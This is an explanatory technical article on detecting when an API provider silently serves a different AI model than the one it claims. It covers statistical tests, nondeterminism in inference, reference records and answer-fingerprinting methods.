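# Detecting silent model substitution behind an API with recorded test questions

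## What silent substitution is and how a recorded-question check works

Silent model substitution is selling access to one AI model and answering with another without telling the customer. It can happen wherever people use a model over an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests to a company's servers and receive the results. The customer has no copy of the model and sees only the text that comes back. One way to check for substitution using only this text is to ask questions that the genuine model answered earlier and compare the new answers with the recorded ones.

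The provider runs the API and decides which model answers each request. It may be the model's developer, a company hosting a model whose weights (the learned numbers that make it up) the developer has published, or a relay that passes requests on to others. The auditor is the user, or someone acting for users, who checks the provider's claim from outside. The claimed model is the version the provider names, and a substitute is any other model or altered copy that answers in its place. Most people depend on a provider even when a model's weights are published. For example, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ventor-QTest* that the smallest deployment described in the official guide for the open model Kimi K2 takes 16 data-centre GPUs.

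### What a request and its answer contain

DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* reference documents a typical request and response format. A request contains a model name, a list of messages and optional settings, such as a length limit. The response contains the answer, the reason generation stopped, the number of tokens (word fragments) read and written, a code for the backend configuration, and a field giving the model. In DeepSeek's example, the model field reads "deepseek-flash". OpenAI's reference shows the same layout, with a request for gpt-6.2-astra returning a record that contains "gpt-6.2-astra".

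The provider's software fills in that field, and nothing ties it to the computation that produced the answer. A provider that swaps the model can keep returning the old name. Wu and colleagues therefore treat model names as claims. They consider returned metadata worth keeping as evidence, but they don't treat it as ground truth.

Asking the model what it is works little better. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open models identity questions 500 times each. At best, the replies named the model's family and developer. Direct questions about size or numerical precision succeeded less than 5% of the time. A provider can also place a hidden prompt before the user's message. When the researchers used such a prompt to tell three non-Llama models that they were Llama, identification by name became much less accurate.

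That leaves the model's ordinary answers, and these vary from one request to the next. A language model builds an answer token by token. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The draw is called sampling, and a setting called temperature, $T$, controls how adventurous it is:

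$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Changing the temperature $T$ changes how often a model gives each answer, even when its weights stay the same. Suppose that at $T=1$ a model asked for a colour would answer "blue" with probability 70%, "green" with 20% and "teal" with 10%. At $T=0.5$ the same scores give about 91%, 7% and 2%; at $T=2$, about 52%, 28% and 20%. An auditor cannot always fix the temperature, because DeepSeek accepts values from 0 to 2 but ignores them when the model reasons before answering. Temperature zero in principle always picks the most likely token, but it does not guarantee repeatable answers. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qwen3 235B produced 80 different completions in 1,000 runs at that setting, because server load changes how the hardware groups its arithmetic.

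So one unexpected answer is very weak evidence of substitution. A model is identified by how often it gives each answer, and some of these patterns are distinctive. In Parikh's example, one model repeatedly answers "petrichor" where most answer "lavender".

### What a provider can swap, and why

The obvious substitute is a smaller model from the same family, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in place of the 405-billion one. A subtler choice is a quantized copy, which stores the claimed model's weights at lower numerical precision and is cheaper to run. The provider might also serve a fine-tuned copy (one with some extra training), an older or newer version, or another company's model. Parikh found a service answering with Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Even a newer version, which may well be better than the one requested, spoils a researcher's comparison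 of results from before and after the switch.

The served configuration consists of the model's weights, numerical precision, added prompts, reasoning setting, sampling settings and serving software, and a change in any of these can change the answers. Whether such a change counts as substitution depends on what the provider promised. For example, serving an 8-bit copy is not substitution if the provider advertised an 8-bit copy.

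The most obvious motive for substitution is money. *KBF* (2026), a study of relays, points to the price gap between flagship and budget models, since a relay that bills for a flagship model but serves a budget one keeps the difference. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that sends requests to a less busy variant when the requested one is overloaded, perhaps without intending to cheat. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, add that providers may alter a model to add a function, such as watermarking its text so that they can recognise it later.

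Developers also switch models for safety reasons, and they have mostly announced it when they do. Anthropic lets API customers opt in to a fallback that retries a request on Opus 4.8 if a safety classifier blocks it on Claude Fable 5. The API annotates the result. In its chat product, Anthropic switches by default, shows a notice and labels the response with the model that answered. OpenAI's coding tool Codex may have been an exception for a time. A statement quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* promised future notifications to users whom safety checks were rerouting, which suggests that the rerouting began before the notifications.

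DeepSeek's plan to replace V4 Pro is an example of announced, rather than silent, substitution. In its release notice for V4.1 Flash on 10 September 2026, DeepSeek (2026) told customers that from 14 September it would route every request for the older V4 Pro to V4.1 Flash, at Flash rates, until a new Pro model arrived. TechNode (2026) reported that API users had received the same message. Anyone who kept requesting "deepseek-v4-pro" would have got a different model under that name, but with four days' notice and at the new model's price. According to its *Change Log* (2026), DeepSeek then dropped the plan and decided "in response to user demand" to keep V4 Pro running after 14 September with billing unchanged.

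A smaller rerouting did take effect when DeepSeek retired V4 Flash and pointed its name, "deepseek-v4-flash", at V4.1 Flash. According to the same log, the name "deepseek-chat" referred to eleven successive models between May 2024 and April 2026, and on 17 October 2026 DeepSeek put a new version behind "deepseek-flash". Because providers often openly change which model a name refers to, an auditor has to establish what the provider claims on the day of the audit. DeepSeek's original notice was still online in November and still described the abandoned plan, so an auditor who read only that page would have accepted Flash answers from V4 Pro as legitimate.

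### The check as a statistical test

Well before the audit, the auditor writes probes, which are inputs designed to test which model is answering. The auditor sends each probe, usually several times, to a source that certainly runs the claimed model, such as the developer's own API or a private copy of published weights. The stored answers, with the settings and dates of collection, form the reference record. The rest of the check is valid only if this source is authentic.

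To run the check, the auditor draws some probes at random from the full set, called the probe pool, and keeps the selection secret until sending them, because a provider that knew it in advance could prepare answers from the genuine model. The auditor sends the probes under the same settings as in the record, reduces the difference between the new and recorded answers to a single number, and flags the service if that number passes a threshold. The auditor must set the threshold before the answers arrive, since choosing it afterwards would let the auditor decide the result. The number of probes should also be fixed in advance. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, run a pilot to work out how many queries they need and fix that number before sending any to the suspect service.

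In statistical terms the auditor tests a hypothesis. Write $P_{\text{spec}}(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the claimed model gives answer $y$ to input $x$, and $P_{\text{actual}}(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the service does. Cai and colleagues state the two possibilities as

$$H_0: P_{\text{actual}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{spec}}(y \mid x) \text{ for all } x$$

$$H_1: P_{\text{actual}}(y \mid x) \neq P_{\text{spec}}(y \mid x) \text{ for some } x$$

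Gao and colleagues treat the problem as a two-sample test. They compare a sample of answers from the reference with a sample from the service to judge whether both could have come from the same distribution. The null hypothesis, $H_0$, is that the provider is honest.

The false alarm rate of an audit is the probability that it flags an honest provider, and its power is the probability that it flags one that substitutes. A simple version of the check counts tells, which are answers that suggest a substitute because the claimed model would rarely give them. Suppose the claimed model produces a tell in 2% of its replies and a particular substitute does so in 20%. The auditor sends 50 probes and flags the service if at least four replies are tells. If the replies are independent, the binomial distribution gives a false alarm rate of 1.8% and a power of 99.4%. Those rates are good for a single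 audit, but the same rule would flag about two of every 100 honest services, and a published accusation can do real damage to a relay.

The hypothesis is also stricter than necessary. An honest provider may run different software or apply its own default prompt, which makes $H_0$ false even though the provider has not substituted the model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that changes in system prompts or decoding settings can shift the answers enough to make existing methods report a substitution. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) addresses this by testing against a range of legitimate configurations instead of a single reference, and sets the threshold so that honest variation stays below it. This seems the right approach, but the more variation the auditor allows, the harder it is to detect a close substitute.

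A rejection shows that the service behaved differently from the reference on these probes, under these settings, during this period. Wu and colleagues stress that text alone cannot reveal which part of the configuration changed or whether the change was intentional. A pass is even weaker evidence, because a test with too few probes passes nearly every service.

### Three questions that need different evidence

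People who ask "which model is this?" may want to know different things. The hypothesis test addresses whether the served model differs from the claimed one, and it requires only a reference record of the claimed model.

Identifying which model is really answering requires records of many candidates. Parikh compares a service's answers with the profiles of 94 models and picks the most likely one. Such a method always names one of its candidates, even when the true model is not among them. It also tolerates more variation than an equality test, since two hosts of one model can differ measurably and both still match that model more closely than any other. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* uses both methods, testing for consistency first and looking for the substitute only if that test fails.

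To check whether the service has changed since last month, a tester needs only its earlier answers for comparison. Gao and colleagues use the same test for this, with the older sample in place of the reference. For a closed model bought directly from its developer, this may be the only check an outsider can run, since no independent copy exists to compare with. But a change is not necessarily a breach, as DeepSeek's October update shows, and a provider that has served the substitute since the first day will look stable.

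### Four kinds of provider

How hard the check is depends mostly on what kind of provider is being checked. A careless provider runs the claimed weights, but its inference software or tokenization may be slightly wrong or different, or it may silently ignore a parameter. Such a provider isn't deceiving anyone, so the main danger is a false alarm.

A substituting provider answers every request with a different model but labels the responses with the claimed model's name. Every test question therefore gives some evidence, and the difficulty of detection depends on how much the two models differ. A swap between unrelated models should show up quickly, but a quantized copy of the claimed model may give the same answers to nearly every question.

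Partial substitution means serving the substitute on only a fraction of requests. It saves the provider less money than full substitution but is harder to detect. In the example above, a provider that uses the substitute for one request in ten produces tells in 3.8% of replies instead of 20%, and the power of the 50-probe test falls from 99.4% to about 12%. The auditor can recover some of that power by sending more probes.

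Under selective routing, a provider sends requests it suspects are probes to the genuine model and other requests to the substitute. All the statistics above assume that the provider treats the auditor's requests like everyone else's. If it doesn't, an audit can return a clean result no matter how many probes it uses, while ordinary customers receive the substitute.

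## Building the record of genuine answers

As the previous section noted, the genuine model may not reproduce its own earlier answer, even at temperature zero. If the reference record held only one answer per question and the auditor flagged any different answer, the auditor could wrongly flag the genuine model.

### Why identical requests get different answers

The cause is rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from the left, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then adds the second 4 and rounds down to 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

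On a busy server, this order can depend on how many other people are using the service. The server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together. Its kernels (the GPU programs that do the arithmetic) split up their sums in whatever way is fastest for that batch size. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, identifies this as the main reason answers vary at temperature zero. The lab found that repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gave exactly the same result every time, which contradicts the more popular explanation that answers vary because GPUs finish parallel work in an unpredictable order. The variation looks random to a customer only because the batch depends on other customers' requests.

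Different rounding slightly changes the scores from which the model picks its next token. Usually this is harmless because one token is far ahead. With two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)}}$$

and a small change $\delta$ in the gap between the scores changes $p$ by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$. That is $0.25\,\delta$ when the tokens are tied but only about $0.01\,\delta$ when the first has a probability of 99%. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found this pattern in four models on four types of GPU. The scores moved by similar amounts everywhere, but the probabilities moved noticeably only when they lay between about 0.1 and 0.9. At temperature zero, such a small shift is enough to flip a near-tie.

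In the experiment mentioned in the previous section, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3 235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Once two answers differ by a token, the model is continuing two different texts, and later near-ties add more differences. There were 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. If an auditor had stored that answer, the genuine model would have failed to match it more than nine times out of ten.

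When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. But these kernels are slower, so most providers have little reason to use them. In a speed test with a smaller model, an improved version took 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26.

The problem is worse for models that reason before answering, because they write a lot of text before the part the auditor wants. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), reasoning models in that comparison diverged on essentially every problem within about 100 tokens. The 2026 paper adds that batch-invariant kernels still depend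 on the GPU architecture, so they don't guarantee the same answer on two kinds of chip.

### How often exact matching fails

Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on their own machines and compared the outputs with those of several API services on 100 queries, always taking the most likely token. The services' outputs never exactly matched the local ones, so an exact-match audit would have flagged every service. Differences in serving software probably contributed to the mismatches, along with batching.

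In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) measured how well one service reproduced its own answers. They sent a dated version of a Qwen model 100 requests, each asking it to rank ten candidate solutions to an arithmetic problem. At least 24 hours later, they sent identical requests. The model returned the same ranking for 78 of the 100, although none of the metadata they recorded had changed.

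They first attributed this to an overnight change, then tested that explanation by repeating the requests within and between days. The table shows the share of identical rankings in these and related experiments.

| Where the requests ran | Identical rankings |
|---|---|
| Original service, runs on the same day | 80.5% |
| Original service, runs on different days | 80.0% |
| Four shared services, runs on the same day | 74% to 88% |
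| Self-hosted model, quiet server | 98.7% |
| Self-hosted model, busy server | 89.3% |

Waiting a day made almost no difference. The self-hosted server used batch-invariant kernels and still didn't reproduce every ranking, even when quiet. Adding eight other streams of requests lowered its agreement to the level of the better shared services. Batching can therefore cause this much variation, though Zhu and Zhang don't claim that it did so on the shared services.

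A ranking of ten items is unusually likely to produce a mismatch, since swapping two neighbours is enough to cause one. The model's first choice stayed the same in 95 of the original 100 replays, but even that rate is too low for exact matching. If each of 20 probes has a 95% chance of matching, independently of the others, a service that hasn't switched models will match all 20 only 36% of the time. At 78% per probe, it will do so less than 1% of the time.

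At temperatures above zero, the service's answers vary by design. The model in the earlier colour example would match its own previous answer with probability $0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 54\%$. An auditor who tolerates some mismatches needs to know how many to expect, and can't estimate that from a single stored answer.

### What to record

The record has to describe how often the genuine model gives each answer. Parikh collected eight answers per model to nearly all of 96 questions and counted them. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses 800 short requests spread over a fixed set of prompts. Wu and colleagues need fewer reference requests because their reference source provides token probabilities, so one request gives the chances of many possible answers. But they treat those probabilities as exact, and their error estimates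 ignore any later drift in the reference.

The number of samples needed depends on the test. The 50-probe example in the previous section assumed that the claimed model gives a tell in 2% of its replies, a rate the auditor has to estimate from the record. Eight answers to one question are far too few, since an answer with a 2% probability will be missing from all eight 85% of the time. The auditor needs about 150 replies without a tell to be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%. If the auditor assumes a rate of 2% but the true rate is 5%, a threshold of four or more tells in 50 replies will lead the auditor to wrongly flag an honest provider 24% of the time instead of 1.8%.

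The false alarm rate depends mainly on the average tell rate over all the probes, so 50 questions with eight answers each contribute 400 replies to the estimate. The auditor should choose the tells from one part of the record and measure their frequency in another, because answers chosen for being rare in a set of replies will look rarer than they really are if they are measured in that same set.

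Rounding adds little error to a record of this size. In Fu and colleagues' measurements, only about 1% of the leading tokens' probabilities varied by five percentage points or more over 50 runs. By comparison, an estimate of a 50% probability from eight answers has a standard error of 18 points.

The raw replies are worth keeping alongside the counts. Parikh lower-cases each reply, merges plurals and spelling variants, and discards unusable replies before counting. An auditor who later changes such rules has to apply the new rules to the old replies too.

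The record should also include the settings, and the auditor should check that they take effect. Parikh used temperature 1, no system prompt and each model's default reasoning setting. Zhu and Zhang found four cases in which a service handled a parameter differently from its documentation, including a length limit that one reply exceeded 39-fold. Another service rejected a temperature of zero. Zhu and Zhang stored every request exactly as sent, along with the raw response, the times, the token counts and the model name returned.

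Some APIs also return a code for the backend configuration. A change in this code is useful evidence, but a constant code doesn't guarantee stable answers. DeepSeek's code stayed constant throughout Zhu and Zhang's test, yet only 88% of its rankings agreed. OpenAI's code took 19 values in one day, and rankings returned under the same code agreed no more often than rankings returned under different codes.

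### Where genuine answers come from

A private copy of published weights is the most trustworthy source of genuine answers, since the auditor knows exactly which files are running. Apart from hardware cost, the main drawback is that an honest provider may use different serving software. When Leshin and colleagues changed only the software under a model they controlled, their test reported a change at the next check. An auditor with a single self-hosted record could mistake a software difference for substitution, so it makes sense to collect answers under more than one serving program. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for one such program, SGLang. This mode could let someone else with the same setup regenerate the record and check it, but it would not make the suspect service's answers more consistent.

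The developer's own API is the natural reference for checking a suspect relay or other host, and it can also be the steadiest source. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored several hosts of the open model Kimi K2. They detected no changes on the API of its developer, Moonshot, while nearly every check of another host, DeepInfra, triggered an alarm.

A developer's API is not always a reliable reference for its own open models. Parikh sent the same questions to every available host of Mistral Small 3.2. The third-party hosts all matched the claimed model, but in two of three runs Mistral's own API looked more like a later release, Mistral Small 2603. Mistral might have been serving the newer model under the older name. Alternatively, the billing records suggest the API was adding a fixed 12-token prefix, which might have changed the claimed model's answers. Parikh left the case unresolved.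 An auditor who used Mistral's API as the reference could have accused the other hosts of substituting the model.

A third-party host is the weakest source, because the auditor has to assume it is honest. If the auditor reaches it through a relay, the relay must send every request to that host, with no fallback to others, which is known as pinning. Using several pinned hosts is safer than using one. Parikh compared each host with the pooled answers of the others on the same day, but that comparison would miss a substitution that most of the hosts shared. A host can also change for innocent reasons. When Leshin and colleagues flagged a change at the host Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

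### When the developer is the suspect

With a closed model, the developer's API can serve as the reference for checking a relay that resells the model, but there is no independent reference for checking the developer. Some closed models are also available through other companies, as Anthropic's Claude models are on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. A difference between the answers from these sources would be worth investigating, but agreement would prove little, because the same developer supplied the model to all of them.

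The auditor can still record answers as early as possible and look for changes since then. Leshin and colleagues' system, Stability Monitor, does this every few hours. It turns replies into vectors, so that it can measure how far apart two replies are, and computes for each prompt

$$E = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are replies from the baseline record and $Y$ and $Y'$ are new ones. The first term measures the distance between old and new replies, and the other two subtract the ordinary variation within each set. If nothing has changed, $E$ should be close to zero. To judge whether the total over all prompts is too large, the system repeatedly shuffles old and new replies together, splits them at random and counts how often a random split gives a total at least as large.

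Stability Monitor adds up evidence over successive checks. In controlled tests, it detected changes of model, version, serving software and numerical precision at the first check after each change, but it took 18 checks to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6. After declaring a change, it uses the latest replies as its new baseline. An auditor should keep the old baseline too, because nobody outside the company can recreate it.

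A detected change can have several explanations. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the weights and configuration behind a model ID stay fixed, but that updates to request routing, safety classifiers or sampling can occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

### How a record gets contaminated

A record can contain a substitute's answers if the auditor collects it through a relay that chooses the host. Parikh built his original profiles this way, through OpenRouter's default routing. On 2 October 2026, the day of his audit, billing data showed that four of ten unpinned requests for Llama 4 Maverick went to the host serving Gemma 4, so about 40% of the answers in a record made that day could have come from Gemma.

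Parikh had in fact collected the Maverick answers in July and September, and few of them came from Gemma. He estimated the contamination by treating each record as a mixture of two sources:

$$P_{\text{record}} = (1-c)\,P_{\text{matching}} + c\,P_{\text{mismatched}}$$

Here $P_{\text{matching}}$ is the answer distribution of the hosts that matched the claimed model, $P_{\text{mismatched}}$ is that of the host that did not, and $c$ is the contaminated share. The estimates of $c$ were 0.5% for Llama 4 Maverick, 2% for Kimi K2.5, 10% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 17% for Mistral Small 3.2. Most of the Mistral contamination came from 30 September, when 64% of the answers in one batch appeared to come from the mismatched source. That source was Mistral's own API, so calling its answers contamination assumes that the other hosts were serving the right model. The contaminating Kimi answers probably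 came from the claimed model with its reasoning turned off.

Contaminating the record with a substitute's answers makes an honest provider look worse and the substitute look better. If a fraction $c$ of the recorded answers comes from the substitute, and the genuine and substitute answer distributions are a distance $d$ apart, then the honest provider's distribution is $c\,d$ from the record and the substitute's is $(1-c)\,d$ from it. When more than half of the recorded answers are contaminated, the substitute is closer to the record than the genuine model is.

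Even 17% contamination can weaken a test. In the 50-probe example, where the genuine model gives tells in 2% of replies and the substitute in 20%, a record with that much contamination would show a tell rate of about 5%. To keep the expected false alarm rate below 2%, the auditor would have to raise the threshold from four tells to seven, which would cut the power from 99.4% to about 90%.

To check whether contamination had affected his audit, Parikh replaced each claimed model's profile with answers from pinned hosts. All four mismatches remained, and 90 of the 91 matching services that he could retest still matched. This is reassuring, but the check is not fully independent, because he chose the pinned hosts from those that had matched the original, mixed profiles.

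### How long a record lasts

To test whether the answers were stable over time, Parikh also questioned 14 models again on 1 October and compared each model's most common answer to each question with the one from runs made between a few weeks and three months earlier. The answers matched on 89% of questions. Two halves of a single day's answers matched on only 84%, partly because each half contained fewer samples, so any drift was too small to distinguish from ordinary sampling variation. But comparing only the most common answers would miss a change such as the most common answer's share falling from 70% to 55%.

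Zhu and Zhang's results also suggest that time alone matters little. When they repeated their test over five more days, agreement was 81.5% within days and 81% between days. One day was less stable, at 78%, and they had recorded nothing beforehand that would have predicted it.

A more serious risk is that the reference source changes its software or model after the auditor has made the record. While the source is still available, the auditor can check for this by sending it some of the probes again on the day of the audit. If its answers differ from the record as much as the suspect's do, the record is out of date and the mismatch is no evidence against the provider. Once a developer has retired a closed model, outside auditors can't run this check and have only the old record to use.

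## Identifying a model version from short answers

Once an auditor has a trustworthy record, they need questions that separate models and a rule for judging the answers. The answers can be very short. One method from 2026 has the model make arbitrary choices, such as naming a colour or a bird, and relies on which answers each model tends to give. Another has the model recall obscure numbers and relies on which ones it gets right and which mistakes it repeats.

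### Scoring one-word answers

Nearly all of Parikh's 96 questions take the form "Name a color. Reply with one word only." The categories range from birds and desserts to philosophers and villains. To identify a service, the auditor uses each of the 94 models' profiles, or recorded answer counts, to work out how probable the service's answers would be, and picks the model with the highest score:

$$S(m)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln\frac{h_i(m)+0.1}{T_i(m)+0.1\,D_i}$$

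The sum runs over the $K$ answers received. For the $i$-th answer, $h_i(m)$ is the number of times that answer appears in model $m$'s profile for the question, and $T_i(m)$ is the total number of answers the profile records for that question. $D_i$ is one plus the number of distinct answers to the question across all models' profiles.

Without the 0.1s, the fraction would be the share of the model's recorded answers that match the one received. But eight samples can't show that a model never gives an answer, and a share of zero would rule out the right model the first time it gave an answer missing from its samples. Adding 0.1 makes an unseen answer very unlikely instead of impossible. Summing the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which treats the answers as independent. Statisticians call this method a naive Bayes classifier.

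Suppose the record holds only two models, A and B, with eight answers each to three questions. A service answers "blue" when asked for a colour, "robin" for a bird and "petrichor" for a smell.

| Answer received | A's record | B's record | Probability under A | Probability under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | blue 8 | blue 6, teal 2 | 8.1/8.3 = 97.6% | 6.1/8.3 = 73.5% |
| robin | sparrow 5, robin 3 | robin 6, sparrow 2 | 3.1/8.3 = 37.3% | 6.1/8.3 = 73.5% |
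| petrichor | petrichor 6, lavender 2 | lavender 8 | 6.1/8.3 = 73.5% | 0.1/8.3 = 1.2% |

Each question has two different recorded answers, so $D_i$ is 3 and every denominator is 8.3. The natural logarithms add up to −1.32 for A and −5.03 for B. The difference is 3.72, so the three answers are about 41 times as probable under A. "Robin" favours B, but "petrichor" favours A more strongly.

A simpler rule would count how many answers match each model's favourite. Here it gives a tie, because two of the three answers match A's favourites and two match B's. Another alternative is to compare whole distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

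$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{M(a)}+\frac12\sum_a Q(a)\log_2\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)},\qquad M=\frac{P+Q}{2}$$

The sums run over every possible answer $a$. The result is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. Parikh tried all three rules on the 66 questions that every model had answered eight times. With one answer to each of 40 questions, the likelihood score picked the right model 92% of the time, counting favourites 76% and the Jensen–Shannon rule 65%. The Jensen–Shannon rule did worst because a single answer per question gives a very poor estimate of a distribution. With two answers per question, it rose to 85% and the likelihood score to 97%.

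### How many answers it takes

To measure accuracy, Parikh set aside two of each model's eight answers to a question, built the profile from the other six and tried to identify the model from the answers set aside. A random guess would be right 1.1% of the time.

| Questions asked | One answer each | Two answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 68.0% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 90.7% |
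| 40 | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 98.7% |

The total number of answers matters most, though asking a new question helps slightly more than repeating one. Asking 40 questions once each works a little better than asking 20 twice.

These figures also give a rough false alarm rate for an auditor who flags every service whose best match is not the claimed model. If the record and the audit were made under the same conditions, the auditor would wrongly flag about 7.5% of honest services with 40 answers and about 1.6% with 96. With few answers, most wrong guesses are models from another family. With all 96, every remaining error is between models in the same family, such as two releases from the same developer. This is a problem for auditors because a cheaper model from the same family is one of the likelier substitutes.

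Choosing the questions well reduces the number needed. Parikh added questions one at a time, each time choosing the one that most increased the probability assigned to the true model, and tested the selection on separate answers. Ten chosen questions, asked twice, identified the model 81% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ten random ones. But when he repeated the selection on the other half of the data, only four of the first ten questions (bird, dessert, landmark and reptile) were the same. Many questions evidently provide similar information, and a particular selection would probably have a smaller advantage on models outside the panel.

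In a harder test, Parikh checked whether the profiles work on a different host by querying ten of the models through DeepInfra under random code names. The scoring program recorded its guesses before anyone revealed which model was which. It got all ten right with the full set of questions and eight with the best 20. Ten out of ten is still compatible with a true accuracy as low as 69%, and some of the recorded answers may also have come from DeepInfra, since the original collection didn't track hosts. In a larger check, 14 models answered 31 questions asked twice on a later day, and their answers identified the right model 98% of the time.

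Adding a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) lowers accuracy more. In the same experiment, Parikh put one before the questions but still used profiles from models without one. With 20 questions asked twice, accuracy fell from 90% to 82% under "You are a helpful assistant." and to 74% under a prompt that named the assistant Ava and called it friendly. Across all test lengths, the loss ranged from 6 to 16 percentage points. A longer test reduced the loss. With 31 questions asked four times, accuracy was 94% and 91% under the two prompts, compared with 100% without a system prompt. If a host adds a harmless default prompt, the tester therefore needs a longer test before treating a mismatch as strong evidence of substitution.

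### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* introduces a method called knowledge-boundary fingerprinting. It is based on the idea that an instruction to be friendly can easily change a model's choice of colour but should have less effect on the boiling point it recalls for an obscure chemical.

Useful questions ask about moderately obscure facts that the claimed model answers consistently and many other models don't. Common facts don't help because most models know them. Very obscure facts don't help because the claimed model guesses and gives a different number each time. The recorded answer need not be correct. A wrong boiling point, for example, is good evidence if the claimed model repeats it and other models don't.

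*KBF* measured this pattern with four models. On questions near the edge of its knowledge, each model repeated its recorded answers 84% to 93% of the time, and the other models matched them 44% to 79% of the time. On common facts, the other models matched 78% to 96% of the answers. On the most obscure facts, the claimed model repeated its recorded answers only 39% to 45% of the time.

The auditor builds the question set by asking the claimed model, through a trusted source, to propose obscure numerical facts in 15 fields such as chemistry, astronomy and programming. Software turns each proposal into a sentence with a blank, such as "The boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane at 1 atm is __ °C". GPT-5.4's recorded answer to this question is 126. Each field has its own rule for when two answers match. Boiling points may differ by three degrees and drug half-lives by 10%, but chromosome counts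 must match exactly.

Two screens then remove weak questions. The first runs each question on the claimed model once at temperature 0 and twice at temperature 0.7, and keeps the question only if all three answers agree. The second runs each question on a small, cheap model, Qwen3.5-9B, and drops the question if the answer matches the claimed model's.

Both screens matter when the number of questions is limited. *KBF* repeatedly drew 200 questions from stored answers and counted how often the audit detected a substitution. With both screens, it detected DeepSeek-V3.2 substituted for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 95 of 100 draws. Without the comparison against the small model, that fell to 38, because DeepSeek also answered more of the remaining questions correctly. Without the repeatability screen, the genuine model's answers vary more, so the auditor has to tolerate more disagreement. Detection of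 Sonnet substituted for GPT-5.4 then fell from 99 draws to 49.

### From discrepancies to a verdict

Even after screening, the genuine model sometimes contradicts its own record. The auditor therefore asks it all the questions again and counts the discrepancies, $k_{\text{self}}$ out of $n_{\text{self}}$ usable answers. This observed rate could be low by luck, so *KBF* replaces it with a cautious upper bound, $p_0$. The bound is the discrepancy rate at which a result as low as the observed one would have only a 1% chance:

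$$\Pr[X\le k_{\text{self}}]=0.01,\qquad X\sim\text{Binomial}(n_{\text{self}},\,p_0)$$

If the genuine model contradicts its record on 13 of 200 questions, the observed rate is 6.5% and the one-sided 99% Clopper–Pearson upper bound is about 12%. A larger question set brings the bound closer to the observed rate.

Now suppose the suspect service gives 200 usable answers and 40 of them disagree with the record. The auditor calculates how often a service with a discrepancy rate of exactly 0.12 would do at least that badly:

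$$\Pr[X\ge 40]=\sum_{j=40}^{200}\binom{200}{j}\,0.12^{\,j}\,0.88^{\,200-j}\approx 0.0008$$

The method flags the service if this probability is below 0.05, which happens at 33 or more discrepancies, so 40 are enough. A substitute that disagrees with the record on 20% of questions would produce at least 33 discrepancies in about 91% of audits.

The cautious bound makes false alarms by chance very rare. If the genuine model's true discrepancy rate were 6.5%, a service running it would reach 33 discrepancies about once in a million audits. But that calculation assumes the answers are independent. *KBF* sends questions in batches of up to ten, so a problem with one request can spoil several answers at once, and a change in the service's settings can affect every answer. In one stress test, a system prompt asking for approximate answers raised the discrepancy rate of a genuine Kimi K2 model to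 20%, and the audit wrongly flagged it.

### How well the method detects substitutes

The main experiment in *KBF* covered 16 models from eight families, using sets of 105 to 681 questions. The researchers audited every model against every other model's record. They counted a substitution as economically relevant if the substitute was in the same price tier as the claimed model or a cheaper one. The method flagged all 155 such substitutions, including 12 within a single family, and none of the 16 genuine services.

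A later test used new question sets for 28 models, 13 of them newer than the original experiment, and again produced no false alarms in 28 controls. The 44 clean results across both experiments are encouraging, but even if all of them were independent, they would show with 95% confidence only that the false alarm rate is below about 7%.

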